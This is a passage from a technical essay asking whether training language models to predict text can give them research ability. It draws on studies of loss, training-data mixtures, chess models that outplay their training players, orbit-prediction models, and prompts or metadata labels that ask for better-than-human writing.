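| Source of variation or error | Size, in nats | Multiple of the assumed gain |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test text (838 million tokens) | 0.0006 | 7 |
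| Different seeds, 50 million parameters | 0.0027 | 30 |
| Same nominal seed, largest difference | 0.0029 | 32 |
| Newer formula, typical error | 0.0056 | 62 |
| Different seeds, 300 million parameters | 0.008 | 91 |
| Chinchilla formula, typical error | 0.0174 | 193 |

With a standard deviation of 0.0027, it would take about 7,200 models trained with the insight and 7,200 trained without it for the difference between the two averages to reach two standard errors. The formulas also can't show how much is left to learn, because they give different values for the loss that no amount of scaling would remove. That loss is 1.42 nats in the Chinchilla formula and 1.03 in the newer one.

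Training doesn't depend on anyone seeing the change, though, because every token the model predicts badly helps adjust it. Under the assumed numbers, 6 trillion tokens of training text include 180 million that depend on an insight. These give a model far more opportunities to learn than a thousand lines of prime factors do.

The average loss is more useful for judging Kulveit's argument that a limited model should put its computation where it lowers the loss most. Ajroldi and colleagues estimate the lowest loss that a developer can reach with *C* arithmetic operations of training as

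L = 1.030 + 60.894 × C^(−0.084)

Near a loss of 2, one per cent more computation lowers the loss by about 0.0008 nats. A developer could therefore get the same 0.00009-nat reduction with about 0.1 per cent more computation for general training. If learning the insights took a larger share of the model's resources than that, using those resources for other improvements would lower the loss more.

### How much of the training text is research

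The assumed share of 3 per cent is realistic for some models. Scientific papers made up 3.5 per cent of the 60 billion tokens in a mixture that *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) describes. The share is much larger in the 5.93 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the composition:

| Kind of text | Billions of tokens | Share, % |
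|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4,510 | 76.1 |
| Academic PDFs | 805 | 13.6 |
| Code | 409 | 6.9 |
| Mathematical web pages | 152 | 2.6 |
| Papers in LaTeX, a typesetting language | 51 | 0.9 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.5 | 0.04 |

The PDFs and LaTeX papers together make up about 14 per cent. At that share, the gain from the assumed insights rises to 0.00043 nats, still only a sixth of the standard deviation between seeds.

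The Olmo team's crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories, but it didn't bypass paywalls, and some of the academic PDFs it collected aren't research papers. The team then discarded PDFs that were more than 30 per cent tables or more than 20 per cent numbers, which may have removed some of the papers richest in data. Some of the web pages, however, are about science.

Developers also choose how much of the training text is research. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different mixtures, measured their loss on the correct answers to test questions, and used the results to set the proportions. This raised the LaTeX papers from 0.2 per cent of the available text to 0.9 per cent of the mixture. A developer could raise the share of research text further, but the supply of such text is limited, and the team avoided repeating any source more than about four to seven times.

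The other two numbers in the illustration are guesses. For the insights to affect the loss as much as the 0.0027-nat difference between seeds, about one in 160 tokens of Olmo 3's research text would have to depend on an insight. In a 10,000-token paper, that would be about 60 tokens instead of the illustration's ten.

### Loss on particular texts and tokens

Measuring the loss on research text separately keeps other text from diluting it, but a low loss on papers can have little to do with research. In *Paloma*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) trained six one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text, and measured their loss on 546 kinds of English text and code. The model trained only on filtered web pages had a perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) of 14 on a collection of academic papers and 391,171 on an overlapping collection in LaTeX.

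The losses were 2.6 and 12.9 nats. Giving every token the same probability would have given a loss of only 10.8 nats, so the model did worse on LaTeX than if it had guessed at random. The filters had probably removed nearly all text of this sort from its training data. At Olmo 3's share of LaTeX papers, learning the notation well enough to bring 12.9 down to 2.6 would lower the average loss by about 0.09 nats. That is 200 times the reduction from the assumed insights in the same mixture, even though the model would learn nothing about the papers' subjects.

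Familiarity may also explain why a model's loss differs between scientific fields. A model that Magnusson and colleagues trained on the Pile, a mixture of many sources, had unusually low loss on some academic fields but not others. They suggest that it benefited from having seen those particular fields in training, rather than from being better at scientific papers in general.

Within any kind of text, common words and fragments account for much of the loss. When Magnusson and colleagues added up the loss for each entry in a model's vocabulary, 5 per cent of the entries contributed about half the total. The model predicts these frequent entries better than rare ones, but they occur so often that even a small loss on each occurrence adds up.

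In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) trained TinyLlama on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and measured its loss on each of the same 320,000 test tokens after every billion. The loss stayed low for 51 per cent of the test tokens, stayed high for 11 per cent, fell notably for 26 per cent and rose for 12 per cent. The fall in average loss therefore came from about a quarter of the tokens.

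They then trained a model to learn only from selected tokens. To select them, they scored each token in the web pages using a reference model trained on half a billion tokens of high-quality mathematics. The score was the loss of the model in training minus the loss of the reference model, so a high score meant that the token was predictable but the model hadn't learned to predict it yet. The model read every token but learned only from the 60 per cent with the highest scores. It got 29.8 per cent of the school word problems in GSM8K right, against 6.4 per cent for a model that learned from every token. During training, accuracy on mathematics problems rose as the loss on the selected tokens fell, but lower loss on the other tokens did not go with higher accuracy.

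This supports the view that a small part of the text can contribute far more to an ability than to the loss. But much of the improvement depended on the reference model, whose training text included mathematics written by GPT models. When Lin, Gou and colleagues trained the reference model on the ordinary web pages instead, the best GSM8K score was only 8.6 per cent, even though the model with that score learned from a larger collection of text. Picking out the tokens that depend on research insights would similarly require a reference model that already had those insights, or a person to mark the tokens.

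### Whether equal loss means equal ability

If research insights hardly affect average loss, two models with the same average loss could differ greatly in research ability. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) reports differences of this kind on a small scale. The researchers generated text from an artificial grammar, so they knew the true probability of every word. The entropy of the text was 3.196 nats. Their models learned to fill in a missing word from the words on both sides of it. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to identify parts of a sentence's grammatical structure from the model's internal state.

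| Model | Loss, in nats | Task A, % correct | Task B, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Training designed to spoil later performance | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Table of the true probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The table of true probabilities did worst, even though it matches the distribution exactly. Larger models also did better than smaller models that had almost the same loss.

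This result weakens the argument from prediction less than it seems to. The classifier used the models' internal states, and the table's only internal state was its list of probabilities. Someone who only prompts a model sees what it writes, and two models that give the same probabilities after every prompt will write the same things equally often, however they compute those probabilities. How they compute them can matter once developers change the models' parameters in post-training, so two equally good predictors might then differ in how well they do research.

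Loss has been a better guide to performance in real models, which are also far from perfect prediction. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese corpus, then tested them with prompts on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small with a lot of training or large with less. Du and colleagues point out that the theory of Liu and colleagues applies only near the minimum loss, which today's large models are nowhere near.

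On eight of the tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which consisted of school and professional exam questions and mathematics word problems, models did no better than chance until their loss reached about 2.2. The weaker models' scores on these four tests therefore gave no sign that stronger models would improve. The 2.2 figure applies only to this corpus and this way of splitting text into tokens.

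Later work mostly supports the link between loss and ability when the training text stays the same. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this link the "perplexity-capability correspondence" and cite evidence that it holds across model sizes, designs and ways of splitting text into tokens, but they also cite an earlier finding that as few as 39 per cent of tasks improve predictably with scale. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching a limited supply of text, all fell on one curve relating loss to ability. For the hardest tests, however, the paper measured ability by the loss on the correct answer, so part of this result shows only that one kind of loss predicts another.

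A model with lower loss does not always perform better on tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's internal numbers towards zero during training. Some had similar losses but performed differently on later tasks, and sometimes the model with the lower loss did worse. Magnusson and colleagues found in preliminary work that lower loss on some kinds of text went with worse scores on certain tasks.

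None of these studies tested research ability. Research insights hardly affect the average loss, but loss could still correlate with research ability if models trained on the same text learn things in roughly the same order. Among schoolchildren, height predicts vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, a lower average loss may show that a model has learned more of what the text can teach, which may include some research skills. The correlation between loss and research ability may not hold when the training text changes.

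### Adding text that has nothing to do with science

A commenter on Barnett's post about the Epoch method argued that developers have probably already used most of the scientific papers they can get, so future models may train on more and more of other kinds of text. The average loss would keep falling, but scientific ability might not improve.

Part of the fall in average loss could come from a change in the mix of text. If the loss is 2.2 nats on research text and 2.0 on everything else, reducing the share of research text from 10 per cent to 5 lowers the average from 2.02 to 2.01 nats, although the model predicts neither kind any better. Developers can avoid this by always measuring loss on the same test text, but the average would still fall if the model improved only on the 90 per cent of that text that isn't research.

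The results in *Paloma* give the objection some support. When Magnusson and colleagues trained models only on web pages, the loss on some specialised kinds of text didn't fall steadily as training continued, and sometimes rose. But most of these texts were full of notation or code, so the models may have lacked practice with the format more than skill in reasoning.

The usual reply is that researchers' skills also help predict a lot of ordinary text. A mechanic on a car forum rules out causes one at a time, and a judge explains why one witness is more believable than another. A gardener writes that the tomatoes by the wall did better, then wonders whether the warmth or the soil helped them. Predicting any of these well takes some of the reasoning a scientist uses to interpret an experiment.

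Learning to reason like a researcher could reduce a model's loss more through ordinary text than through research papers, even if it helps less on each token it affects. Suppose that, in the original illustration, the skill also saves 0.3 nats, a tenth as much, on one in a thousand of the other tokens. The extra gain is 0.97 × 0.001 × 0.3, or 0.00029 nats, about three times the gain from research text.

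The reply is stronger for some parts of research than for others. Ordinary text gives a model plenty of practice at weighing evidence and following short chains of cause and effect. It gives much less practice at following an argument through thirty pages of algebra, or at judging which of several open questions in plant biology deserves a season's work. A model would have to learn those skills mainly from research papers.

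### Loss on the results of new papers

Researchers could settle much of this by measuring a model's loss on the reported results of new papers. Olmo 3's pretraining text ends in December 2024, so they could use papers about experiments run after that date. They would give the base model each paper's introduction and methods, without the title, the abstract or anything else that reveals the result. They would then measure the loss only on the words that state the finding, such as "taller" or "shorter".

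If a model predicts "taller" using only the fact that the word appears in three in four greenhouse reports, its average loss on the word is 0.81 bits, as before. Suppose a better model can use the methods to divide the trials into two equal groups, with the plants growing taller in 95 per cent of one group and 55 per cent of the other. Its average loss on the word is 0.64 bits. With about 50 reports, the difference would typically reach two standard errors. Detecting the assumed insights in the loss averaged over all tokens would take thousands of training runs, because so many of those tokens have nothing to do with the insights.

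To test the commenter's objection, researchers could train a series of models on the same research papers but increasing amounts of other text. If the loss on the result words fell along with the average loss, ordinary text would be teaching the models something that helps with research. If it stayed at 0.81 bits while the average fell, the models would be improving at other things. The loss might also stay at 0.81 bits because nothing in the introduction and methods helps to predict the results, so the researchers would need to test how well experts can predict them from the same pages.

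## Experiments with chess players and planetary orbits

Researchers have used chess games and simulated orbits to test two claims that are hard to test on research papers. One is that a predictor can't outperform the people it models. Chess is suitable for testing this because players have ratings. The other is that a good predictor learns the underlying law, which researchers can check with simulated orbits because they already know the law.

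### Why a faithful copy gets an average score

The claim that a model can't beat its contributors is true under some conditions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, assume that several players contribute equally to the record of every position, and that each possible move has a score, such as the chance of winning after it. A model that matches the distribution makes each move as often as the players do on average, so its expected score is the average of theirs. With *k* players, and R(fᵢ) for the expected score of player *i* over all the test positions,

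R(model) = [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] / k ≤ the highest R(fᵢ)

An average can't exceed its highest value, so some player does at least as well as the model. Better training makes no difference, because the proof already assumes an exact match. Zhang and colleagues call it transcendence when a model does better than every one of its contributors.

The bound applies only if the model makes moves with the probabilities it has learned. Sampling at a temperature τ below 1 raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so they add up to 1. When τ is near zero, the model always makes its most probable move, and the paper compares this to a majority vote among the players. It proves that the model transcends its contributors at every low enough temperature exactly when this vote scores better than the best player over all the positions.

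In one of the paper's chess positions, White has pinned a black rook to the queen, which means that the rook is shielding the queen from attack. Black has to move the rook to the square e4, because every other move loses a lot of material. Suppose the model learned from three players, each prone to a different mistake:

| | Rook to e4, % | Mistake 1, % | Mistake 2, % | Mistake 3, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
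| Anna | 40 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Carla | 45 | 0 | 0 | 55 |
| Model, temperature 1 | 41.7 | 20 | 20 | 18.3 |
| Model, temperature 0.5 | 60 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| Model, temperature near 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each player finds the right move less than half the time. At temperature 1 the model does worse than Carla, as the proof implies. But the remaining probability is split among three mistakes, so the right move is still the most likely one, and the model picks it more often as the temperature falls.

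If all three players made the same mistake, a low temperature would make the model play worse. The model would give that mistake a probability of 58.3 per cent, and at a temperature near zero it would make the mistake every time and lose the material. A low temperature removes errors that differ from person to person but makes shared errors more frequent. It can also help when all the games come from one player. If that player always knows the right move but picks a move at random one time in five, a model trained on the games will play perfectly at a low temperature.

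### Models trained on weak players' games

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained models with about 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, a free chess site. They used about a billion games from 2023 and capped the players' ratings at 1000 for one model, 1300 for another and 1500 for a third. The models learned to predict the written record of each game one character at a time, and were not given the board, the rules or the players' ratings. The researchers then rated the models over 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, and counted a game as lost if a model failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

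At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500. By the usual formula, a player rated 1500 would score about 95 per cent of the points against one rated 1000. These two models exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

Most of the gain came from a small number of positions. In 100 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than five in some positions. It also raised the share of the model's moves that matched Stockfish's preferred move from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. This fits the idea that weak players move sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment, and do so in different ways.

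Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed to beat its cap because its training games were less varied. In positions that came up more than 100 times in samples of a million games, the players' choices had the most entropy in the data capped at 1000, less at 1300, and the least at 1500. On this account, a player rated 1000 plays roughly like a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 2000 also knows things that nobody rated 1500 knows. A vote among players rated 1500 could not supply that knowledge.

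Three sets of games are too few to establish this, and the measurement leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. A model of this size that can't see the board may also be unable to play much above a 1500 rating, whatever games it learns from. *CHSM8* (2026) describes a newer chess model that also learned only by prediction. It took 89 per cent of the points in 200 games against a model trained on players rated up to 1500. The paper gives that cap as a reason to expect a large gap, but the match doesn't show how much of the gap came from the cap and how much from the newer model's design.

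### Three routes past the contributors

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways a model can outperform every contributor to its training data. It can remove noise (as the chess models did), select the right expert for each question, or generalise by combining what different experts know. The researchers tested each way with simulated experts who wrote about an invented world, so the models couldn't have been trained on any of the facts before.

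In an experiment on noise removal, GPT-2 was trained on text by 100 experts, each of whom knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and was wrong about the rest. The model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly at temperature zero, but did only about as well as a single expert at temperature 1. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 were split among many wrong ones, so the right answer was the most common.

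A model can select the right expert without a low temperature if people write mostly about what they know. The average-score bound then no longer applies, because it assumes that every contributor is equally likely to be the source of each text. Suppose a botanist and a chemist each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly in their own subject and 30 per cent in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both subjects, each would score 60 per cent. If the botanist wrote 80 per cent of the text on botany and the chemist wrote 80 per cent of the text on chemistry, a model that matched their writing would score 78 per cent (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30). In the invented world, models came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1 or 10 per cent of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they seldom wrote about things they didn't know.

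A model that takes either of these routes gives answers that some contributor already had. Over a long piece of work, though, such answers could add up to something new. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and mathematicians get each step right nine times in ten but make varied mistakes. One mathematician would get all 20 steps right about 12 per cent of the time. A model that took the most popular choice at each step would always get them all right, and might produce a proof that nobody had written.

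The same vote would work against an unusual idea. If one researcher in a thousand would think of the right hypothesis, a model at low temperature will almost never propose it. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could find.

Of the three routes, only generalising could give a model a single answer that none of its contributors had. Suppose one paper reports that the greenhouse treatment contains a certain hormone, and another, by people who have never heard of the treatment, reports that this hormone speeds up cell division. A model that combines the two findings has a hypothesis that neither group had.

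Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that needed two facts, each known to a different expert. They trained a billion-parameter model on six million paragraphs of single facts and 80,000 examples of combined facts in which one expert knew both parts. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly but answered only 34 per cent of the questions that needed two experts. A simple guessing rule would have scored 20 per cent. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the score to 37 per cent, and having the model write down the linking fact before answering raised it to over 60 per cent.

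Writing down the link splits the problem into two smaller ones, each of which some expert could solve. This is a reason to expect models to combine findings better when they can reason in writing, and it makes the lack of such reasoning in finished papers a more serious loss. Joining two known facts is a modest kind of discovery, however. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their three routes don't cover what they call "skill discovery", and their experiments don't test whether a model could invent a method or concept that its experts lacked.

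### A model that predicted orbits without Newton's law

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed astronomers to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. The same law also helps to explain tides and the flight of a cannonball. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that could predict orbits as Kepler did would also learn what Newton knew.

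Researchers used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, and trained a model with 109 million parameters to predict where the planets would go next. The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems that were not in its training data.

To find out what else the model had learned, Vafa and colleagues trained 100 copies of it on different new tasks, with only 100 examples each, and looked at how the copies filled in the rest. A learner with few examples has to rely on what it has already learned. If the model kept track of masses, distances and speeds, it should easily learn any quantity that depends on them in a simple way. The copies often gave similar answers for planets in very different states, and different answers for planets in nearly the same state.

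The researchers also trained the model to report the force on each planet in our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1 per cent of the points. Its answers for the other points were poor. They then trained it to report the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used software to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The software found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The software found Newton's law in all five samples when it instead fitted the answers of a simple statistical method that used the true masses, positions and speeds.

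An experiment with the board game Othello suggests how a model can learn to predict so well while learning little else. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always predicted legal ones. When the researchers trained one of these models further to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but its board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. The model had learned enough about the board to predict which moves were legal, and its original training hadn't rewarded it for learning more.

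### What critics say of the orbit test

The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* concluded from this study that AI models were "inherently ill-equipped" to learn a robust set of laws. Vafa made a narrower claim in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), explaining that the team had asked only whether models had made the leap so far, not whether they could.

The Algorithmic Bridge also pointed out that the orbit model was about ten thousand times smaller than the largest language models. Vafa and colleagues did test three large models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model 450 positions from an orbit and the strength of the force at ten of them. Most of the models' estimates of the force at the other positions were poor. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, and all three models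 had been through post-training, so this is weak evidence about what models learn from prediction.

An orbit also doesn't contain all the information in Newton's formula. A heavy planet and a light one at the same distance from a much heavier sun move in the same way, because the planet's mass cancels out of its acceleration. Nobody can therefore calculate the strength of the force on the planet from its positions alone. The statistical method that led to Newton's law used the masses, which the model didn't have.

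The researchers' precautions partly answer this objection. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces within each orbit so that the planet's mass no longer mattered. In the search for formulas, they supplied the true force at two points in every test system. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose orbits do reveal their masses. That model led to another nonsensical formula.

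*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the model received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, and the model started training with no information about which tokens were neighbours. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained model's internal representation of these tokens, the fit had an R² of only 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. A model that represents positions this imprecisely can't accurately calculate distances, or the gravitational force that depends on them.

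They then gave their own models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. These models predicted orbits better than models that used tokens. When the researchers gave a model 100 earlier positions, its internal state recorded the shape of the ellipse almost exactly (an R² of about 0.998) but the force less precisely (about 0.9), so the model had in effect learned Kepler's law. When they gave a model only the last two positions, its internal state recorded the force almost exactly (0.999) and the ellipse less precisely.

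A model with only two positions has to work out the acceleration, which comes from the force. Over a short interval Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Liu and colleagues showed the model two positions because they already knew that Newton's law works this way, so they supplied part of the answer. Their simulated planets also all circled a sun of the same mass. In the original experiment the suns' masses varied, and two positions wouldn't reveal how strongly each sun pulls.

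The models with long histories also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. In this experiment, the more accurate models used Kepler's description rather than Newton's. Even a perfect predictor would not need Newton's law here, since a single planet orbiting a fixed sun follows an ellipse exactly. Like the sapphire on its greased thread, this example counts against the strongest form of the premise that predicting an effect well requires modelling its cause.

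Learning physics can still help a model predict orbits. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained models of about the same size as Vafa's on 100,000 orbits. They trained some of these models to also output the planet's angular momentum, a measure of its motion around the star that stays constant along the orbit. These models made better forecasts, even though they didn't use that output when forecasting. Training on prediction alone evidently hadn't taught the other models everything that would have helped them predict. But more accurate estimates of physical quantities did not always lead to better long-run forecasts. Constant angular momentum is also equivalent to another of Kepler's laws, so the improvement doesn't show that learning Newton's force would improve a model's forecasts.

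In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that many different models of the world can do equally well on a single narrow task. One remedy is to train on more varied tasks. Ellipses describe the orbit of one planet around its sun but not chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both. A model trained to predict both would be more likely to learn the laws.

Human text covers a far wider range of events than a collection of orbits, so a model trained to predict it should benefit more from learning general laws, especially those that already explain many things people write about. At the frontier of research, the record is often narrow, as with the first case histories of a new disease, and several explanations may predict it equally well. Human researchers then look for an experiment whose result the explanations predict differently. A model trained only to predict the existing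 record cannot improve its predictions by choosing between the explanations until somebody has run that experiment and written up the result.

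## Prompting a model to write as a better researcher than any who exists

A model trained on ordinary researchers' work might do better research than they do if asked to write as a better researcher. Sutskever proposed this to Patel in March 2023. He said that if the network is capable enough, you can ask it what a person with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, and it may be able to extrapolate even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. He argued that a model that predicts people well should also be able to guess what someone with a new combination of characteristics would do.

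A predictor that matches the distribution of human text writes good and bad papers in the same proportions as people do. Someone who wants only good papers, or better papers than people write, needs a prompt that makes such papers the likely continuation. If this works, it supports the premise that a model of research can be run to do research.

### How a prompt changes the prediction

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) examines such prompts in detail. It treats a prompt as evidence about the world. The model has to infer what sort of world would contain the text and then predict what comes next. It can infer earlier facts from later ones. If somebody finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was probably already there yesterday. Similarly, if a text opens with an expert account of an unsolved problem, its author is probably an expert, and the rest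 will probably be expert too. The ideal predictor still averages over all possible authors, but the prompt changes the weight of each.

What a model infers from a prompt depends on what else it has learned. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a report that Evan Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to live near his family, while a model that had learned that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake. A prompt meant to suggest a brilliant author may likewise lead a model to infer something else.

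The team tried two prompts on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Both asked for a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of making advanced AI systems do what people intend. When the prompt was only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that there was no single solution and gave general advice, such as defining the system's goals. This was a reasonable prediction, since a paper with that title would probably not have contained a solution. The team then put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, referring to the Alignment Research Center, a research group. This time the model wrote that it was presenting a full solution and would set out the solution's principles and strategies.

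The second text only introduced a solution without giving one. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't tell whether it was the model's best attempt or just a prediction of what a report claiming success would say. GPT-3.5 had also been post-trained, and when they tried the same approach on an older base model, adding the group's name didn't seem to help. The trials show that a few words can change what kind of document a model writes, but not that they can improve the research in it.

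### Authors who are mistaken, joking or writing today

Prompts like these can fail because a text that announces a great discovery can have other explanations. Suppose that out of 1,000 texts claiming to solve a famous problem, one is correct, 989 are sincere but mistaken, and ten are fiction. Someone adds quotations to the prompt from independent experts who praise the solution, and such praise appears in half the correct texts, half the fictional ones, and one in a thousand of the mistaken ones. They then add a label showing that the text comes from a scientific journal, which rules out all but one in a thousand of the fictional texts but none of the others.

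| Prompt | Correct, % | Mistaken, % | Fiction, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 0.1 | 98.9 | 1.0 |
| Title and praise | 7.7 | 15.2 | 77.1 |
| Title, praise and journal label | 33.5 | 66.2 | 0.3 |

Praise makes a correct solution 77 times as likely, but it also makes fiction the most likely explanation, because novelists can invent experts as easily as discoveries. Hubinger and colleagues mention a similar risk with a prompt for "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could also be the title of an April Fools' joke. They propose adding evidence that a joke would be unlikely to include, such as news reports from reliable outlets, technical reviews, and researchers' digitally signed statements that the solution is valid.

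Too much evidence of this kind may make the text so improbable that the best explanation is that somebody made it up to prompt a model. The model could then continue it with more of the prompt, because that is what that person would write next.

Another idea is to put a future date on the text. Researchers in 2050 will presumably know more than today's researchers, so a model that could predict their writing would give us their results early. But all of a model's training data comes from the past, so the most likely author of a text with a future date may be someone in the present imagining the future. Even when Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a different date, it tended to write from the standpoint of its own time, for example by using "today" to mean the present rather than the date in the prompt.

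They also asked an earlier version of GPT-3.5 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. The model often accepted an article dated before 2022 but rejected the same article with a later date. Its answers were erratic, and it might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100. It also accepted a report on midterm elections dated to a year that had none. The team originally included an example in which a future date seemed to improve the model's answer, but removed it because they decided the effect wasn't clearly real.

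Even a model that treated the date as real would face the problem of hidden facts. A greenhouse paper from 2050 would build on trials from the 2030s and 2040s. The model can't learn the results of those trials by predicting the paper, so it would have to make them up. In mathematics, the intervening results follow from what is already written down, so the model could in principle work them out, but it would have to do several decades of mathematics to write one article.

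If the model instead predicts present-day texts, its output may not show all its abilities. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a predictor might be able to solve a problem that no living author could plausibly solve. If prompted for a present-day paper on that problem, it would correctly predict one that fails to solve it.

### Training on labelled text

Hubinger and colleagues suggest training a model on text labeled with its true date and web address. A user could then ask for a text with a future date and a reliable source, and the model would be less likely to treat the date as fictional. This requires developers to keep the labels accurate, because a model trained on false labels will predict that other labels may be false too. A second suggestion is to train on texts in order of their dates, so that the model always predicts texts newer than those it has seen. The model would get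 much more practice at predicting a short way ahead than at predicting decades ahead.

Researchers have tested labels for source, though not for date. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. For the first 90 per cent of training, each document began with the name of the website it came from. The researchers left the names out for the rest, so that the model would also work without them. They then put different site names before the same quiz questions:

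| Site name before the question | Common-sense questions, % correct | Elementary science questions, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The model was the same in every row, so it already had what it needed to score 60.9 per cent when it scored 53.6. The name of the trivia site made correct answers more likely without adding any facts.

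The site can be fictional. Gao and colleagues invented a suitable name for each of ten benchmarks, such as "factquizmaster" for science questions, and gave the model five worked examples with each question. With these names, the model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2 per cent. The same names raised the score of a model trained without labels by only 0.1 points. A model can therefore respond sensibly to a source it has never seen, at least when the name resembles names it has seen. But the gain was small, and writing like a better quiz site requires much less extrapolation than writing like a better scientist.

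Asking directly for quality has helped even less. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on educational web pages, most of which carried a score from 0 to 5 for educational value. Putting "Quality Score: 5" before test questions raised the average over nine benchmarks from 46.6 to 47.0 per cent. A model trained without labels scored 46.7. Five was the highest possible score, so the researchers were asking for text like the best training pages, not for anything better.

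Fan and colleagues got a larger improvement from full web addresses, with an average of 48.3 per cent when they supplied a fitting address at test time. But when they followed Gao and colleagues' training schedule, the model did no better than one trained without labels. They suggest differences in training text, models and test software may explain this. *Beyond URLs* (2025) finds that detailed labels, including finer quality scores, speed up training, while coarse ones make no noticeable difference.

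Training with labels can also make a model worse at inferring what kind of text it is reading when it has seen only a little of it. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) showed this using artificial languages. A model that is always given the source's name has less need to learn to recognise the source from the text itself.

Some developers now label their training text because labels make the text that follows easier to predict. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on texts labeled with their content type, language, domain and source. Adding the date would be easy for many kinds of text. But a label with next year's date would not have appeared in training, so the model's response to it would depend on what the model had learned about how writing changes from year to year.

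### Asking for a higher score than the records contain

Sutskever's proposal resembles a method in reinforcement learning, where the effect of asking for better performance is easier to measure. A program learns from records of earlier attempts at a task to predict the next action, given the situation and the attempt's final score. Someone then asks for a high score, and the program takes the actions it predicts for an attempt with that score. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives the conditions under which this works.

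Suppose that gardeners use two methods to make plants grow taller. The good method works nine times in ten, but only one gardener in ten uses it. The poor method works one time in ten, and everybody else uses it. The gardeners succeed 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 per cent, of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a successful gardener used the good method is

P(good | success) = P(good) × P(success | good) / P(success) = 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.18 = 0.5

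A program that imitates successful gardeners can't distinguish skill from luck using successes alone. It therefore uses each method half the time and succeeds in 50 per cent of its attempts, which is far better than the average gardener but far worse than the 90 per cent it would achieve by always using the good method.

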